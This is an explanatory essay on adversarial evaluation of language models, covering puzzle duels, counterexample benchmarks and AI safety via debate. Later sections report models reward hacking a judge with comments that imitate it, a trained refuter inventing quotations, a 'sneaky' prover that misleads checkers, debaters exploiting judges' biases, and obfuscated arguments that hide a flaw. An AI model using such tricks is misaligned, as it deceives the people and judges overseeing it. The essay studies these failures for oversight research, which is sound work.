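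The idea comes from the public duels of Renaissance mathematicians. In 1535, Antonio Maria Fior challenged Niccolò Tartaglia. Each man left thirty problems with a notary and had fifty days to work on the other's. Tartaglia solved all thirty and Fior solved none. *MathDuels* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest, based on this duel, in which language models write mathematics problems.

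### One round of The Token Games

Two models take turns as proposer and solver. A round has up to four steps:

1. The proposer writes a short function in the programming language Python. The function takes one input, a number or a piece of text, and returns either True or False. The proposer also writes down an input that makes it return True, and keeps this answer private.
2. A computer runs the function on the private answer. If the result isn't True, the puzzle is invalid, the solver gets a point and the round ends.
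3. If the puzzle is valid, the solver sees the function and names an input of its own.
4. The computer runs the function on that input. If the result is True, nobody scores. Otherwise the proposer gets a point.

Suppose the proposer writes this function:

```
def mystery(x):
    root = round(x ** 0.5)
    digits = sum(int(d) for d in str(x))
    return 100 <= x <= 999 and root * root == x and digits == 19
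```

The solver has to find a three-digit square number whose digits add up to 19. The round can end in three ways:

| Proposer's private answer | Solver's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 667, which is not a square | None needed | The solver scores |
| 676, which is 26² | 289, which is 17² | Nobody scores |
| 676 | 298, which is not a square | The proposer scores |

The solver can give any input that works, even if it differs from the proposer's, and the computer doesn't have to assess how either model reached its answer. DeepSeek's model once built a puzzle whose intended solution was 233,341,700,023, and GPT-5.5 found that 1 also worked.

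The private answer proves that the puzzle has a solution, so the solver's role is to refute a different claim, that it won't find one. With unlimited time it could always succeed by trying every number and every piece of text in order of length until one worked. If both models played perfectly, neither would score in any round, so the duels can separate models only because their reasoning is limited.

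### What happened in 918 duels

In the October 2026 revision of their study, Henniger and Poesia entered 18 models in a tournament. Each pair of models played six duels, with each model proposing first in three of them, for a total of 918 duels. Each duel had 14 rounds, and each model was the proposer in seven. The tournament cost about $2,400, or less than $3 a duel.

Proposers failed in 83.7% of the 12,852 rounds. About two thirds of these failures were puzzles that the solver solved, and the rest were invalid. The results for eight of the models show how differently they failed:

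| Model | Valid puzzles it solved | Its own puzzles that were invalid | Rounds it won as proposer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 6.2% | 60.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 97.6% | 9.7% | 38.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.7% | 10.5% | 33.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.2% | 3.6% | 28.7% |
| GPT-5.5, low effort | 89.3% | 66.4% | 9.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 69.5% | 3.2% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3 Coder | 53.4% | 95.0% | 0.6% |
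| GPT-4o | 20.8% | 74.8% | 0.1% |

GPT-5.4 was the only model that won most of its rounds as proposer. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, almost always wrote a valid puzzle, but its opponents solved nearly all of them. When GPT-5.5 ran with little time to reason, it tried puzzles that were too hard for it to build, and two thirds of its private answers were wrong.

An invalid puzzle gives the opponent an unearned point, so a model benefits greatly from not attempting puzzles beyond its ability. Across all its duels, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 189 points and conceded 187. GPT-5.5 at low effort was a much better solver and won five times as many rounds when proposing, but it scored 287 points and conceded 527.

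The two rows for GPT-5.5 also show that a result depends on the model's settings. In the first version of the study, from February 2026, GPT-5.2 came last of ten models, with 98% of its puzzles invalid, though it was near the top on two exams. Henniger and Poesia suspected that whoever ran the exams had let it reason for longer. Longer reasoning may also help explain why GPT-5.4 beat the newer GPT-5.5 as a proposer. GPT-5.4 wrote about 22,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per turn, and GPT-5.5 about 9,000.

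Every pairing took place three times in each order, so the results can be checked for consistency. In 61% of cases the result was the same all three times, and in 18% the same model both won and lost. Consistency varied widely between models. GPT-4o's results were identical in 97% of cases, mostly because it was so weak, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's were identical in only 44%. A single duel between two models of similar strength is therefore weak evidence about which is better, and the ranking depends on having many duels.

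The newest models in the tournament, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, were a generation behind the leaders by the end of 2026, so the 83.7% figure may not hold for their successors. GPT-5.4 already won more often than not as proposer, whereas in February the best proposer, GPT-5.2 Pro, had won only 43% of the time.

### Setting puzzles and solving them

Good solvers tend to be good proposers. In the February version, the rank correlation between the two abilities was 0.85, where 1 means that both rank the models in the same order and 0 means that the two rankings are unrelated. One exception was Gemini 3.1 Pro, which solved a smaller share of puzzles than Claude Sonnet 4.6 but won two and a half times as many rounds when proposing.

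Henniger and Poesia compared the ratings from their duels with five established benchmarks. They calculated the ratings with the Elo formula, counting a drawn duel as half a win. They also rated the models separately as proposers and as solvers.

| Benchmark | What it contains | Correlation with duel rating | Correlation with solver rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI | Visual pattern puzzles | 0.84 | 0.90 |
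| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| TextQuests | Text adventure games | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering tasks | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Specialists' questions | 0.69 | 0.82 |

Each of these figures comes from only 13 to 17 models, so they are rough. The 0.69, for example, could plausibly be anywhere from 0.26 to 0.91. None of the correlations disappeared when any one model was removed, which is somewhat reassuring because GPT-5.2 alone had distorted the February figures.

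The proposer ratings and the duel ratings had the same correlations, to three decimal places, with four of the five benchmarks. The two ratings must rank the models in nearly the same order, so who wins a duel depends mainly on who writes better puzzles. That makes sense, because the stronger models already solve most of the puzzles they see and have little room to improve at solving.

Writing better puzzles may not be a single ability. In *MathDuels*, 19 models each wrote 30 mathematics problems and tried to solve the other models' problems. Xu, Jin and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 was the best solver there too, but Gemini 3.1 Pro was by far the best author. Other models solved only 62.9% of its problems, the lowest share for any author. The two models' order as proposers therefore reversed when the rules changed.

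At least two differences could account for this. In *MathDuels*, each model first writes itself instructions for inventing a hard problem, then writes the problem, then makes it harder, and this procedure may suit some models better than others. The answers also have to be single mathematical expressions, which leaves less room for programming tricks. The best problems there were often short. GPT-5.2 wrote a topology problem involving many technical concepts, and 17 models solved it. Only 11 solved its two-sentence problem about counting the ways to colour the corners of a twelve-sided figure under certain restrictions.

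### Do proposers adapt during a duel?

In The Token Games, the proposer receives the puzzles and outcomes from earlier rounds, which it could use to identify its opponent's weaknesses. The solver receives only the current puzzle, so only the proposer can adapt during the duel.

Puzzles get harder as the game goes on. Opponents solved 594 of the 918 puzzles in the first turn and 490 of the 918 in the last. Every model proposed equally often at each turn number, so the drop can't come from stronger proposers having the later turns. Valid puzzles that the solver failed to solve rose from 117 to 174, which accounts for a little over half of the drop. The rest came from invalid puzzles, which rose from 207 to 254 as proposers tried to write harder puzzles and sometimes made mistakes.

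Almost all of the change came early. By the sixth turn, when each model had proposed three times, the number solved had fallen to 480, and after that it stayed between 478 and 511. If the proposers had been steadily learning about their opponents, the number should have kept falling.

Henniger and Poesia also gave the valid puzzles to three models outside the duels: Qwen3.8 27B, Grok 4 Fast Reasoning and GPT-5.4 Nano. These models did worse on later puzzles too, which rules out that solvers simply got worse as a duel went on. It also suggests that the later puzzles are harder for all models, not only for the opponent, since a puzzle aimed at one model's particular weakness wouldn't necessarily be hard for others.

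The early rise could have a simpler explanation. The instructions tell the proposer not to repeat earlier puzzles, so a model that starts with its most familiar idea will drift towards stranger puzzles even if the results don't influence it. One could test this by showing proposers the history of a duel against a different opponent, or the earlier puzzles without the results. If the new puzzles got harder just as fast, the opponent's answers would not be causing the rise.

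Either way, a duel is a much weaker search for weaknesses than the training of the Go adversaries, because a proposer has only seven attempts and its weights don't change.

### When the setter need not know the answer

An earlier tournament did vary how much the models could see of past rounds. In *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval* (Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown, 2025), models wrote short programs and asked one another what the programs would print. A computer ran each program to get the right answer, and the model that set the question had to supply nine wrong ones. The answering model chose between the right answer and three of the nine wrong ones, and repeated this with different selections until the estimate of how often it answered correctly settled. A game lasted 50 rounds, and each model's new question had to be different enough from its earlier ones.

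Four models played this game under five conditions, which ranged from seeing nothing of earlier rounds to seeing every question and every model's score on it. The rankings hardly changed, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet first and Claude 3 Haiku last each time. When models could see their own scores, some adjusted the difficulty of their questions a little. Gould and colleagues conclude that these models could make only limited use of the information, and they expect better models to do more with it. Because they ran only one game per condition, they could easily have missed a modest effect.

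Gould and colleagues had four weaker models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Haiku) write all the questions, then gave them to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4. More surprisingly, the questions separated the two stronger models and ranked them in the same order as when those two later set questions as well.

A model can set a puzzle it can't solve if a computer works out the answer, just as someone who can't multiply two ten-digit numbers in their head can set that problem as a test if they have a calculator. In The Token Games, the proposer has to work out the answer without a computer, and weak models make poor examiners under this rule. GPT-4o set 714 puzzles in that tournament, of which 180 were valid, and opponents solved 179 of those.

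Weak models can set puzzles that rank stronger ones only while the stronger models still get some of them wrong. Gould and colleagues point out that every question would be trivial for a model able to run code. They also note that the setters might all share a blind spot, in which case none of their questions would test it.

Gould and colleagues also report that the models could write questions that favoured themselves. The full set of questions showed no consistent pattern of this kind, but one appeared when they kept only the questions that the setter had answered correctly more than 55% of the time. Four of the six models then did best, relative to their competitors, on their own questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came close to doing so, and Claude 3.5 Haiku had no questions left.

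Some of the setter's advantage would appear even if the models wrote questions at random. Suppose two equally good models each answer a random 60% of one model's questions correctly. If we keep only the questions that the setter got right, it scores 100% on them and the other model still scores 60%. Gould and colleagues are right that a system which checked its own answers before asking could gain an advantage this way. But that advantage would come from the checking, so it wouldn't show that a model knows its own strengths when it writes the question.

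The tournament was better at finding unexpected gaps between models. On one question, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash were right every time, while the other four models were right 5% of the time. Guessing among the four options would have been right 25% of the time, so the other four models had presumably misread the program in a way that ruled out the right answer. An overall ranking would hide this gap, since Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked below Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the four models that did worse than guessing.

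### When a model judges the answers

Both tournaments restrict the questions to ones that a computer can check by running code. Chen, Zhang and Zhai (2026) dropped this restriction in *Evaluating from Benign to Dynamic Adversarial*. Their benchmark is based on the Korean television series *Squid Game* and sends 52 models through six elimination rounds. In the fourth, called marbles, one model can ask another any question, aiming at its opponent's weak points. The questioner takes a chip from its opponent if the answer is wrong and loses one if the answer is right. It receives the result after each question and can change its approach. The game ends after 20 rounds or when one model has no chips left.

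The questions mostly tested factual knowledge. Nearly all the models were better at answering than at stumping their opponents, and the questions did little to separate the best ones. On average, 91.3% of the models that reached the marbles game survived it. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that models have trouble challenging a top model when they must invent their own questions, which fits the high failure rate of proposers in The Token Games. But the survival rate is weak evidence, because it fell to 50% when they moved the game to the start of the tournament.

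A language model and people judged the answers together. Chen and colleagues report that the judge and the human raters agreed about 95% of the time, but they measured this on a different game, a debate in which the raters had to say whether a debater had changed position. That is much easier than deciding whether an answer to an obscure question is right. The judge in the debates, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was also one of the contestants.

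Without a mechanical check, the questioner no longer has to prove that its question has an answer. A judge that knows less than both players can give the point to the wrong one, and will do so most often on the hardest questions, the ones that matter for ranking strong models. If the judge shares a false belief with one of the players, that player gains from it every time the subject comes up. But the players can ask about history, medicine or any other subject where a short program can't check the answers.

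*MathDuels* lies between the two. A program compares each answer with the author's, and if any solver disagrees, GPT-5.4 reviews the problem and all the answers. It can throw the problem out, as it did with 11 of the 570, or decide that a solver was right and the author wrong. This catches authors' mistakes that The Token Games would only penalize. But GPT-5.4 is also the highest-rated solver in the tournament, so a mistake it tends to make could leave its rating unharmed, and Xu, Jin and colleagues separately checked the choice of judge.

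### Puzzles that are hard for the wrong reason

Some calculations are easy in one direction and hard in the other. Multiplying 1,009 by 1,013 to get 1,022,117 is quick, but finding the two factors from the product takes far longer. Cryptographic hash functions are an extreme case. They turn any text into a string of fixed length, and the only known practical way to recover the text is to guess it. A proposer could pick a random password, publish its hash and ask for the password. Reasoning would not help the solver, and the proposer would have shown only that it knew hashes are hard to reverse.

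Strong proposers did go in this direction. GPT-5.5 wrote 27 puzzles with elliptic-curve cryptography, which no other model used, and GPT-5.4 beat Grok 4.20 with six simple-looking lines that concealed a factoring problem. Other puzzles depended on recalling specific facts. One by GPT-5.5 required a number from the first entry in Bitcoin's ledger, which Claude Opus 4.7 had memorized. Another, by Gemini 3 Flash, relied on a quirk in how Python hashes −1.

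The rules make the trick somewhat less effective, because the models have to work everything out without running code. DeepSeek's model used the modulus 1,022,117 in a small cipher puzzle and lost the round because it got the arithmetic wrong. GPT-5.5 lost one of its elliptic-curve rounds by misremembering one digit of a 64-digit constant. Making a working cipher puzzle therefore takes skill, but much of that skill is doing long calculations without a mistake.

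To address the worry about impossible puzzles, Henniger and Poesia gave each valid puzzle back to its proposer, without the proposer's notes. In 95% of cases, either the opponent had solved the puzzle in the duel or the proposer now solved it again. They think puzzles that rely on memory are usually a poor strategy, since the opponent may have memorised the same facts.

The 95% is less reassuring than it looks because it includes all the puzzles that opponents had solved, which were already known to be solvable. Of the roughly 2,090 puzzles that the solver failed to solve, the proposers could solve about 77% again. The remaining 23% include 99 of GPT-5.4's 431 winning puzzles, which is why its figure on the combined check is only 85.2%.

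Removing those 99 wins doesn't overturn the result. GPT-5.4 would still have won 46% of its rounds as proposer, and GPT-5.5 would have won 36% after the same adjustment. The three outside solvers also found GPT-5.4's puzzles the hardest. They solved 33%, 2% and 35% of them, compared with at least 92% of Claude Haiku 4.5's. The check can't show that the puzzles needed good reasoning. A model that hides a password may guess the same one when it sees the puzzle again, simply because it tends to think of passwords like that.

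Letting the solvers run code would help to settle this. They would then solve a small cipher at once, while a puzzle that needs an idea would stay hard. When Xu, Jin and colleagues tried this on problems by their four strongest authors, the solvers' error rate fell only from 25.0% to 21.1%, so most of the difficulty in those problems was evidently not arithmetic. Nobody knows the corresponding figure for The Token Games, where the error rate could fall much further.

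### What a rating in the pool means

Henniger and Poesia argue that duels can't become too easy in the way an exam can, since a stronger model can always write a harder puzzle. *MathDuels*, by Xu, Jin and colleagues, offers some support. In its tournament, 27.6% of the problems written by GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were too hard for at least one of the three solvers that had been best before those two arrived, compared with 8.0% of the problems written by other models. (The paper counts 275 problems by the two newcomers, which is hard to square with 30 per model.) However, 39% of all the problems in the tournament were solved by every solver.

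Duels can also stop being informative when the puzzles are too hard. If two models could both write uncrackable hash puzzles without error, each would win all seven of its rounds as proposer, and every duel between them would end 7–7. The two models would receive equal ratings even if their other abilities differed.

A model's rating also depends on its opponents. Of the 189 points that Claude Haiku 4.5 scored, 176 came from opponents' invalid puzzles. If the organisers replaced GPT-4o and Qwen3 Coder with two careful proposers, Claude Haiku 4.5 would lose many of those points.

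The agreement with other benchmarks shows that the duels measure something that exams also measure, at a fraction of the cost. This agreement isn't evidence that a highly rated model is reliable in use, since the exams don't establish that either. Chen and colleagues found only a weak correlation, 0.37, between their whole tournament and a popular ranking based on users' votes, and they present this as a merit because it suggests they are measuring something new. If high agreement counts as success for one benchmark and low agreement for another, then correlation with other rankings is not much evidence that a benchmark is good.

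Estimating a failure rate from a duel requires knowing how often people ask questions like those in the duel, as with the natural probabilities of other cars' manoeuvres. Few people ask a chatbot for a program that prints its own text. How much a failure matters also depends on how the answer is used. Claude Opus 4.8 once lost a round because it put the wrong kind of quotation marks around the right answer to such a puzzle. That mistake would have crashed a program that took the answer as input, though a person reading it on a screen would hardly have noticed.

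## How good are language models at refuting a wrong answer?

When a model fails to solve a puzzle in a duel, the proposer's private answer proves that the puzzle was solvable. A refuter's failure is harder to interpret, because the claim may be true or the refuter may have missed the flaw. Surviving many attempts at refutation is therefore strong evidence for a claim only if the refuter is skilled. Researchers can measure this skill by giving models claims that are known to be false.

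### Breaking a wrong program

Computer programs suit this kind of test because a computer can check the refutation. Suppose a program is supposed to find the largest product of any two numbers in a list, but it multiplies the two largest. It gives the right answer for every list of positive numbers. But for the list −5, −4, 1, 2 it gives 2, while the right answer is (−5) × (−4) = 20. That list is a counterexample, and anyone can confirm it by running the program.

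*Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, 2025) introduced REFUTE, a benchmark of 324 wrong programs that people had submitted to Codeforces, a programming contest site. A model is given the problem and the wrong program and must produce an input on which the program fails. The best model found such an input for fewer than 9% of the programs. Judging by contest ratings, the same model could have solved about 48% of the problems from scratch.

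The 48% is an estimate, since Sinha and colleagues did not have the model solve these problems. The difference is still surprising, because a model that can write a correct program could run it alongside the wrong one on thousands of random inputs and look for one where the outputs differ. This doesn't work if the model's own program is also wrong, or if the mistake appears only on rare inputs. A contestant who has tested her program has usually already fixed the mistakes that common inputs reveal.

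Newer models have done much better on a similar task. Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *CodeHacker*, chose programs that had passed one set of tests but failed the contest's official tests. Their refuter can run the program it is attacking, do calculations in Python, and revise its attack after a failure. It can also write a program that generates the input, which helps when an attack needs a list of 100,000 numbers. The table shows how many of the wrong programs each model broke, with step-by-step reasoning switched on or off:

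| Model | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 64.8% | 23.8% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 51.4% | Not tested |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 38.4% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 35.7% | Not tested |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.6% | 10.0% |

These figures can't be compared directly with the 9% because the programs were different, the refuter had more help, and an input also counted if it made the program crash or run out of time. But the extra help alone doesn't explain much of the gap. GPT-5-Mini's rate fell only from 51.4% to 46.6% when it could no longer revise its attacks. Reasoning made a much larger difference, and models stronger than any in the table were available by the end of 2026.

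The more wrong programs a refuter can break, the stronger the evidence that a surviving program is correct. Suppose that 50 of 100 programs are wrong. A refuter that breaks 9% of the wrong programs leaves about 45, so 48% of the surviving programs are still wrong. A refuter that breaks 65% leaves about 18, or 26% of the survivors. Even when the better refuter finds no mistake, that is only moderate evidence that the program is correct.

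Weak refuters had been inflating models' scores. The tests in an existing collection of contest problems caught about 85% of wrong programs, and adding the new counterexamples raised this to 96%. When Shi and colleagues used stricter tests to mark programs written by four models, one of which ran both with and without reasoning, the scores fell by 1.7 to 3.5 percentage points.

### Disproving a conjecture

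A counterexample must also be a case the claim was meant to cover. If the problem above had promised that all the numbers would be positive, the list with −5 and −4 would not count as a counterexample. Shi and colleagues wrote a separate program to reject forbidden inputs, and the refuter attacked that program too until the program stopped making mistakes. In mathematics, some of the limits on a claim may be unwritten.

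*Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (Jenne, Brown and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's models on 200 conjectures chosen at random from recent mathematics papers. The models had up to three attempts to prove or refute each conjecture, with a stronger version each time. They proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs, and a fresh copy of the same model accepted 84% of these. The first attempt typically cost about a dollar.

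Many of the counterexamples were very simple. One was a graph (a network of points and lines) with a single point, and another was the trivial group, which has only one element. Whoever posed these conjectures probably meant to exclude such cases but didn't say so. One model's output described its counterexample as refuting the conjecture "exactly as stated", then listed ways to reword the conjecture so that the counterexample would no longer apply. A counterexample like this reveals a flaw in the wording, which may be useful to the author, but the idea behind the conjecture may still be right.

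The models that reviewed the accepted counterexamples from the first two attempts judged that a specialist would have tried about 60% of them early. Some of these conjectures may never have had a serious attempt. But AI systems also disproved much older and harder conjectures in 2026, including the Erdős unit distance conjecture and the Jacobian conjecture, so the best of them can refute more than carelessly worded conjectures.

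The reviewing model may share the first model's mistakes. A formal counterexample avoids this problem because a computer can check every step. *Learning to Disprove* (2026) describes a way to train models to produce formal counterexamples. False statements with known counterexamples are scarce, so the method generates many more by mechanically altering existing statements. The trained models did substantially better than other leading models on three new benchmarks.

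### Debate before a judge

No program can check whether a business plan is sound or a historical argument is right. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed letting two AI systems argue about such questions in front of a human judge. The systems take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so each system has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

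The hope is that the judge can settle an argument that is too long for her to read. Suppose a proposer claims that eight receipts come to 96. The receipts are for 12, 7, 9, 15, 4, 11, 8 and 20, so the real total is 86. At each step, the proposer has to split her claim into two smaller ones, and the refuter chooses one of them to challenge:

| Step | The proposer's two claims | The refuter challenges |
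|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first four come to 43 and the last four to 53 | The last four |
| 2 | The fifth and sixth come to 15, the seventh and eighth to 38 | The seventh and eighth |
| 3 | The seventh is 8 and the eighth is 30 | The eighth |

The judge looks at the eighth receipt, sees 20, and rules for the refuter. She has checked three additions and one receipt. With 1,024 receipts, she would need to check ten additions and still only one receipt.

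The method works because whenever the proposer splits a false total into two parts, at least one part must be false, and the refuter can follow the false part down to a single receipt. If the total is right, the proposer can give true subtotals every time, and any receipt the refuter chooses will confirm them. As in Hintikka's games, checking one line of play can replace checking them all because the refuter chooses which part to challenge.

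Irving and colleagues describe the advantage using complexity theory. A judge with limited time who checks an argument by herself can settle problems in NP, the class where a correct "yes" has a short proof. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes the quantified Boolean formulas that Xu and Lieberherr's program played, and most researchers believe it is much larger than NP.

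Their first experiment used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a simple image classifier that saw only a few pixels of each picture, and two programs competed to convince it by choosing which pixels to reveal. With six pixels revealed, the debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

Ordinary arguments don't divide into parts as neatly as receipts do. In OpenAI's example of a debate about where to go on holiday, one system recommends Alaska, the other recommends Bali, and the first replies that the passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The judge can check that claim much more easily than compare all possible holidays. But a late passport rules out only Bali, so it doesn't show that Alaska is the best choice.

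### Does a refuter help the judge?

The first encouraging results with language models came from debates in which the judge lacked some of the evidence. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two models argued about a text that the judge couldn't read. Debates between strong models helped weaker judges, and optimising the debaters' arguments for persuasiveness made the judges more accurate. Part of the benefit came from the quotations the judges saw, since debate helps less when judges can read the text themselves.

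Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested debate without hidden evidence. A strong model answered a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and defended its answer. A second copy of the model then agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. For comparison, the judge also heard the proposer defend its answer without a refuter. The score in the last column, macro-F1, gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers:

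| Debaters | Judge | Task | Problems each could solve alone | Change in the judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61% and 29% | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63% and 13% | +14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 74% and 65% | +14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 68% and 59% | +1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65% and 52% | −0.2 points |

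The last two changes are too small to distinguish from chance. In the other three pairings, the judge mainly became less likely to accept wrong answers.

A debater that solves many more problems than the judge may still not help. The gap is larger in the last pair than in the third, yet the refuter in the last pair didn't help. Elasky and colleagues found that the refuter has to be better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and that the judge has to check the refuter's objections instead of summarising them. Both conditions held in the three successful pairings and neither held in the other two, so the experiment can't show which matters more. Five pairings are also too few to establish a rule, but a developer could test both conditions before relying on a debate.

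Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to judge which of two statements about an unfamiliar technology, such as supersonic aircraft, was true. About half of them started with a mistaken general belief about the subject. When people read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again, the share of correct answers rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model instead argued for one of the two statements and answered their questions, the share went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

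The judges improved, but their final accuracy is low for a question with two possible answers. The percentages fit a group of 92 judges, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 afterwards. If 92 people answered by tossing coins, 53 or more would be right about one time in eleven. The debate corrected some false beliefs but did not make the judges reliable. In another experiment, groups of judges decided by weighted vote, and their accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

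When language models judged the debates, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that fall could be due to chance. These judges knew most of the answers beforehand, so a persuasive false argument could mislead them on more questions than a true one could correct.

A judge may also respond to the wrong features of an argument. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) describes a set of debates in which one debater used an argument designed to exploit a common bias. Human judges sided with that debater in 121 of 196 cases, and only 59 correctly identified the debater afterwards. The eight judges who decided by looking for inconsistencies chose that debater only twice, but eight people are too few to show that this is a good defence.

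### Training the refuter

In these experiments the debaters mostly argued with the skills they already had. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained one of Google DeepMind's Gemini models to play both proposer and refuter on hard mathematics problems. A weaker model, which was not trained during the experiment, judged the answers. The proposer's reward was the share of the judge's votes it won, and the refuter's reward was the remaining share. Kenton and colleagues knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

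Without a refuter, the proposer learned to fool the judge, and its rewards kept rising while its answers got worse (reward hacking). By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained comments written to look like the judge's. The proposer did not develop this trick when it trained with a refuter, and accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a refuter, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when Kenton and colleagues rewarded correct answers directly. The judge could solve only 66.7% of the problems itself.

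The stability matters more than the gain of two percentage points, because on a problem without known answers, nobody could tell when accuracy had peaked and training should stop.

In early experiments, training against a frozen refuter worked no better than training without one, so the refuter had to learn too. But when both players learn, a steady win rate may mean either that both have stopped improving or that they are improving at the same pace. To tell which, Kenton and colleagues matched saved versions of each player against slightly earlier and later versions of its opponent. Both players improved at first and seemed to level off before the halfway point of training.

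A refuter that learns to win debates can also learn to deceive, because its objections can't be checked as directly as a counterexample to a program, which either works or doesn't. In the early experiments, the refuter learned to write very long objections and won almost every game because the judge favoured length. A limit of 50 to 150 words stopped this, but it also kept the refuter from fully explaining subtle mistakes. Instructing the refuter to confirm correct answers made no difference in the end, because it was rewarded more for objecting.

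With an even weaker judge, the refuter invented quotations from the proposer's solution. Letting the proposer reply then raised accuracy considerably, close to the level the stronger judge had reached with one objection and no reply. Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from such replies, but their refuters had not been trained to win and may have had less practice at bluffing.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, used a different game to make solutions easier to check. They were concerned that a model trained only to get the right answer may write solutions that are hard to follow. Their method trains three kinds of model in repeated rounds:

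- A small verifier learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
- A "helpful" prover learns to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
- A "sneaky" prover learns to write wrong solutions that the verifier accepts.

The verifier learns from the sneaky prover's solutions to catch mistakes it has missed. As the verifier gets harder to fool, the helpful prover has to write solutions that a small model can distinguish from clever fakes. During training, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier more robust. People with limited time also got better at checking the helpful prover's solutions, although no human took part in the training game.

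The same people got worse at checking the sneaky prover's solutions. So the training improved readability only for the model rewarded for being right, and also produced a model better at misleading people. More generally, developers train attacking and defending language models together, so that each faces stronger opponents as it improves.

### A flaw that neither side can find

The refuter of the false total could win by adding up the receipts to see which half was wrong. A dishonest proposer can sometimes arrange an argument so that nobody can tell which part is wrong.

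*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a dishonest proposer claims that a number is prime. The number has hundreds of digits and is the product of two large primes. A quick calculation can show that it isn't prime but doesn't reveal the factors, and no known method can find them in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. The proposer divides all the smaller numbers that might be factors into ten ranges and claims that no range contains a factor.

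Both players know that at least one of these claims is false, but the refuter can't tell which range to challenge. If she guesses wrong, the debate moves to a true claim and she loses. If she guesses right, the proposer divides that range into ten smaller ones and she has to guess again, so she will almost certainly lose even though she is right.

Researchers ran into the obfuscated arguments problem in practice before anyone had a theory of it. BlueDot Narrated's *Debate Update*, an audio version of a report on debates between people, describes how a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. The researchers had fixed several other problems with their rules but had no fix for this one.

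The judge can't side with a refuter just for saying that there must be a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest refuter could say the same about any long, correct argument. Making the proposer write out the whole argument in steps that a person can check may not work either. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the full version may be far too long even for an AI system to produce, whereas debate was attractive because it explores only one path through such an argument.

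### Asking for probabilities instead

In the version by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the proposer (the "prover") still divides her claim into smaller ones, but the refuter (the "estimator") estimates how likely each is to be true. The prover then picks one of these claims and says whether its estimate is too high or too low. If she is right, she gains in proportion to the error, and if she is wrong, she loses. The debate continues with that claim, and a human judges the last one.

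In the example with ten ranges, suppose for simplicity that exactly one range contains a factor. The estimator can say that the number is certainly not prime and that each claim about a range has a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks a range at random and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time. Her average gain is

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

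The prover also gains nothing on average by saying that 90% is too high, because she knows nothing about where the factor is. The estimator no longer has to find the flaw and only has to give probabilities that the prover can't improve on.

A dishonest estimator might try to defeat a true claim by giving everything a low probability. An honest prover could then pick a smaller claim she knows is true and gain by saying the estimate is too low. The rewards grow at each level, so she can make up for earlier losses once a lie is exposed.

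This works only if the honest prover can answer every smaller claim that might come up and has a stable argument, meaning one that isn't too sensitive to errors in any of its parts. In a stable argument, if each smaller answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε, where ρ is a fairly small number.

Suppose an argument needs 100 claims to be true, and all of them are. The estimator says that exactly one is false and that it is equally likely to be any of them. Each claim then gets a probability of 99%, which is only one percentage point too low, but the conclusion gets 0%. The prover can gain very little by challenging any single estimate. An honest estimator would also give these estimates for an argument with one hidden flaw, so rules that reward them in that case must also reward them here.

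By contrast, suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug found that it works, and the claim is that most studies support it. To overturn this claim, an estimator would have to doubt a quarter of the favourable studies. If she spreads her doubt evenly across all the favourable studies, her probability for each one is 25 percentage points too low, which is easy to challenge. In this example, ρ is 4.

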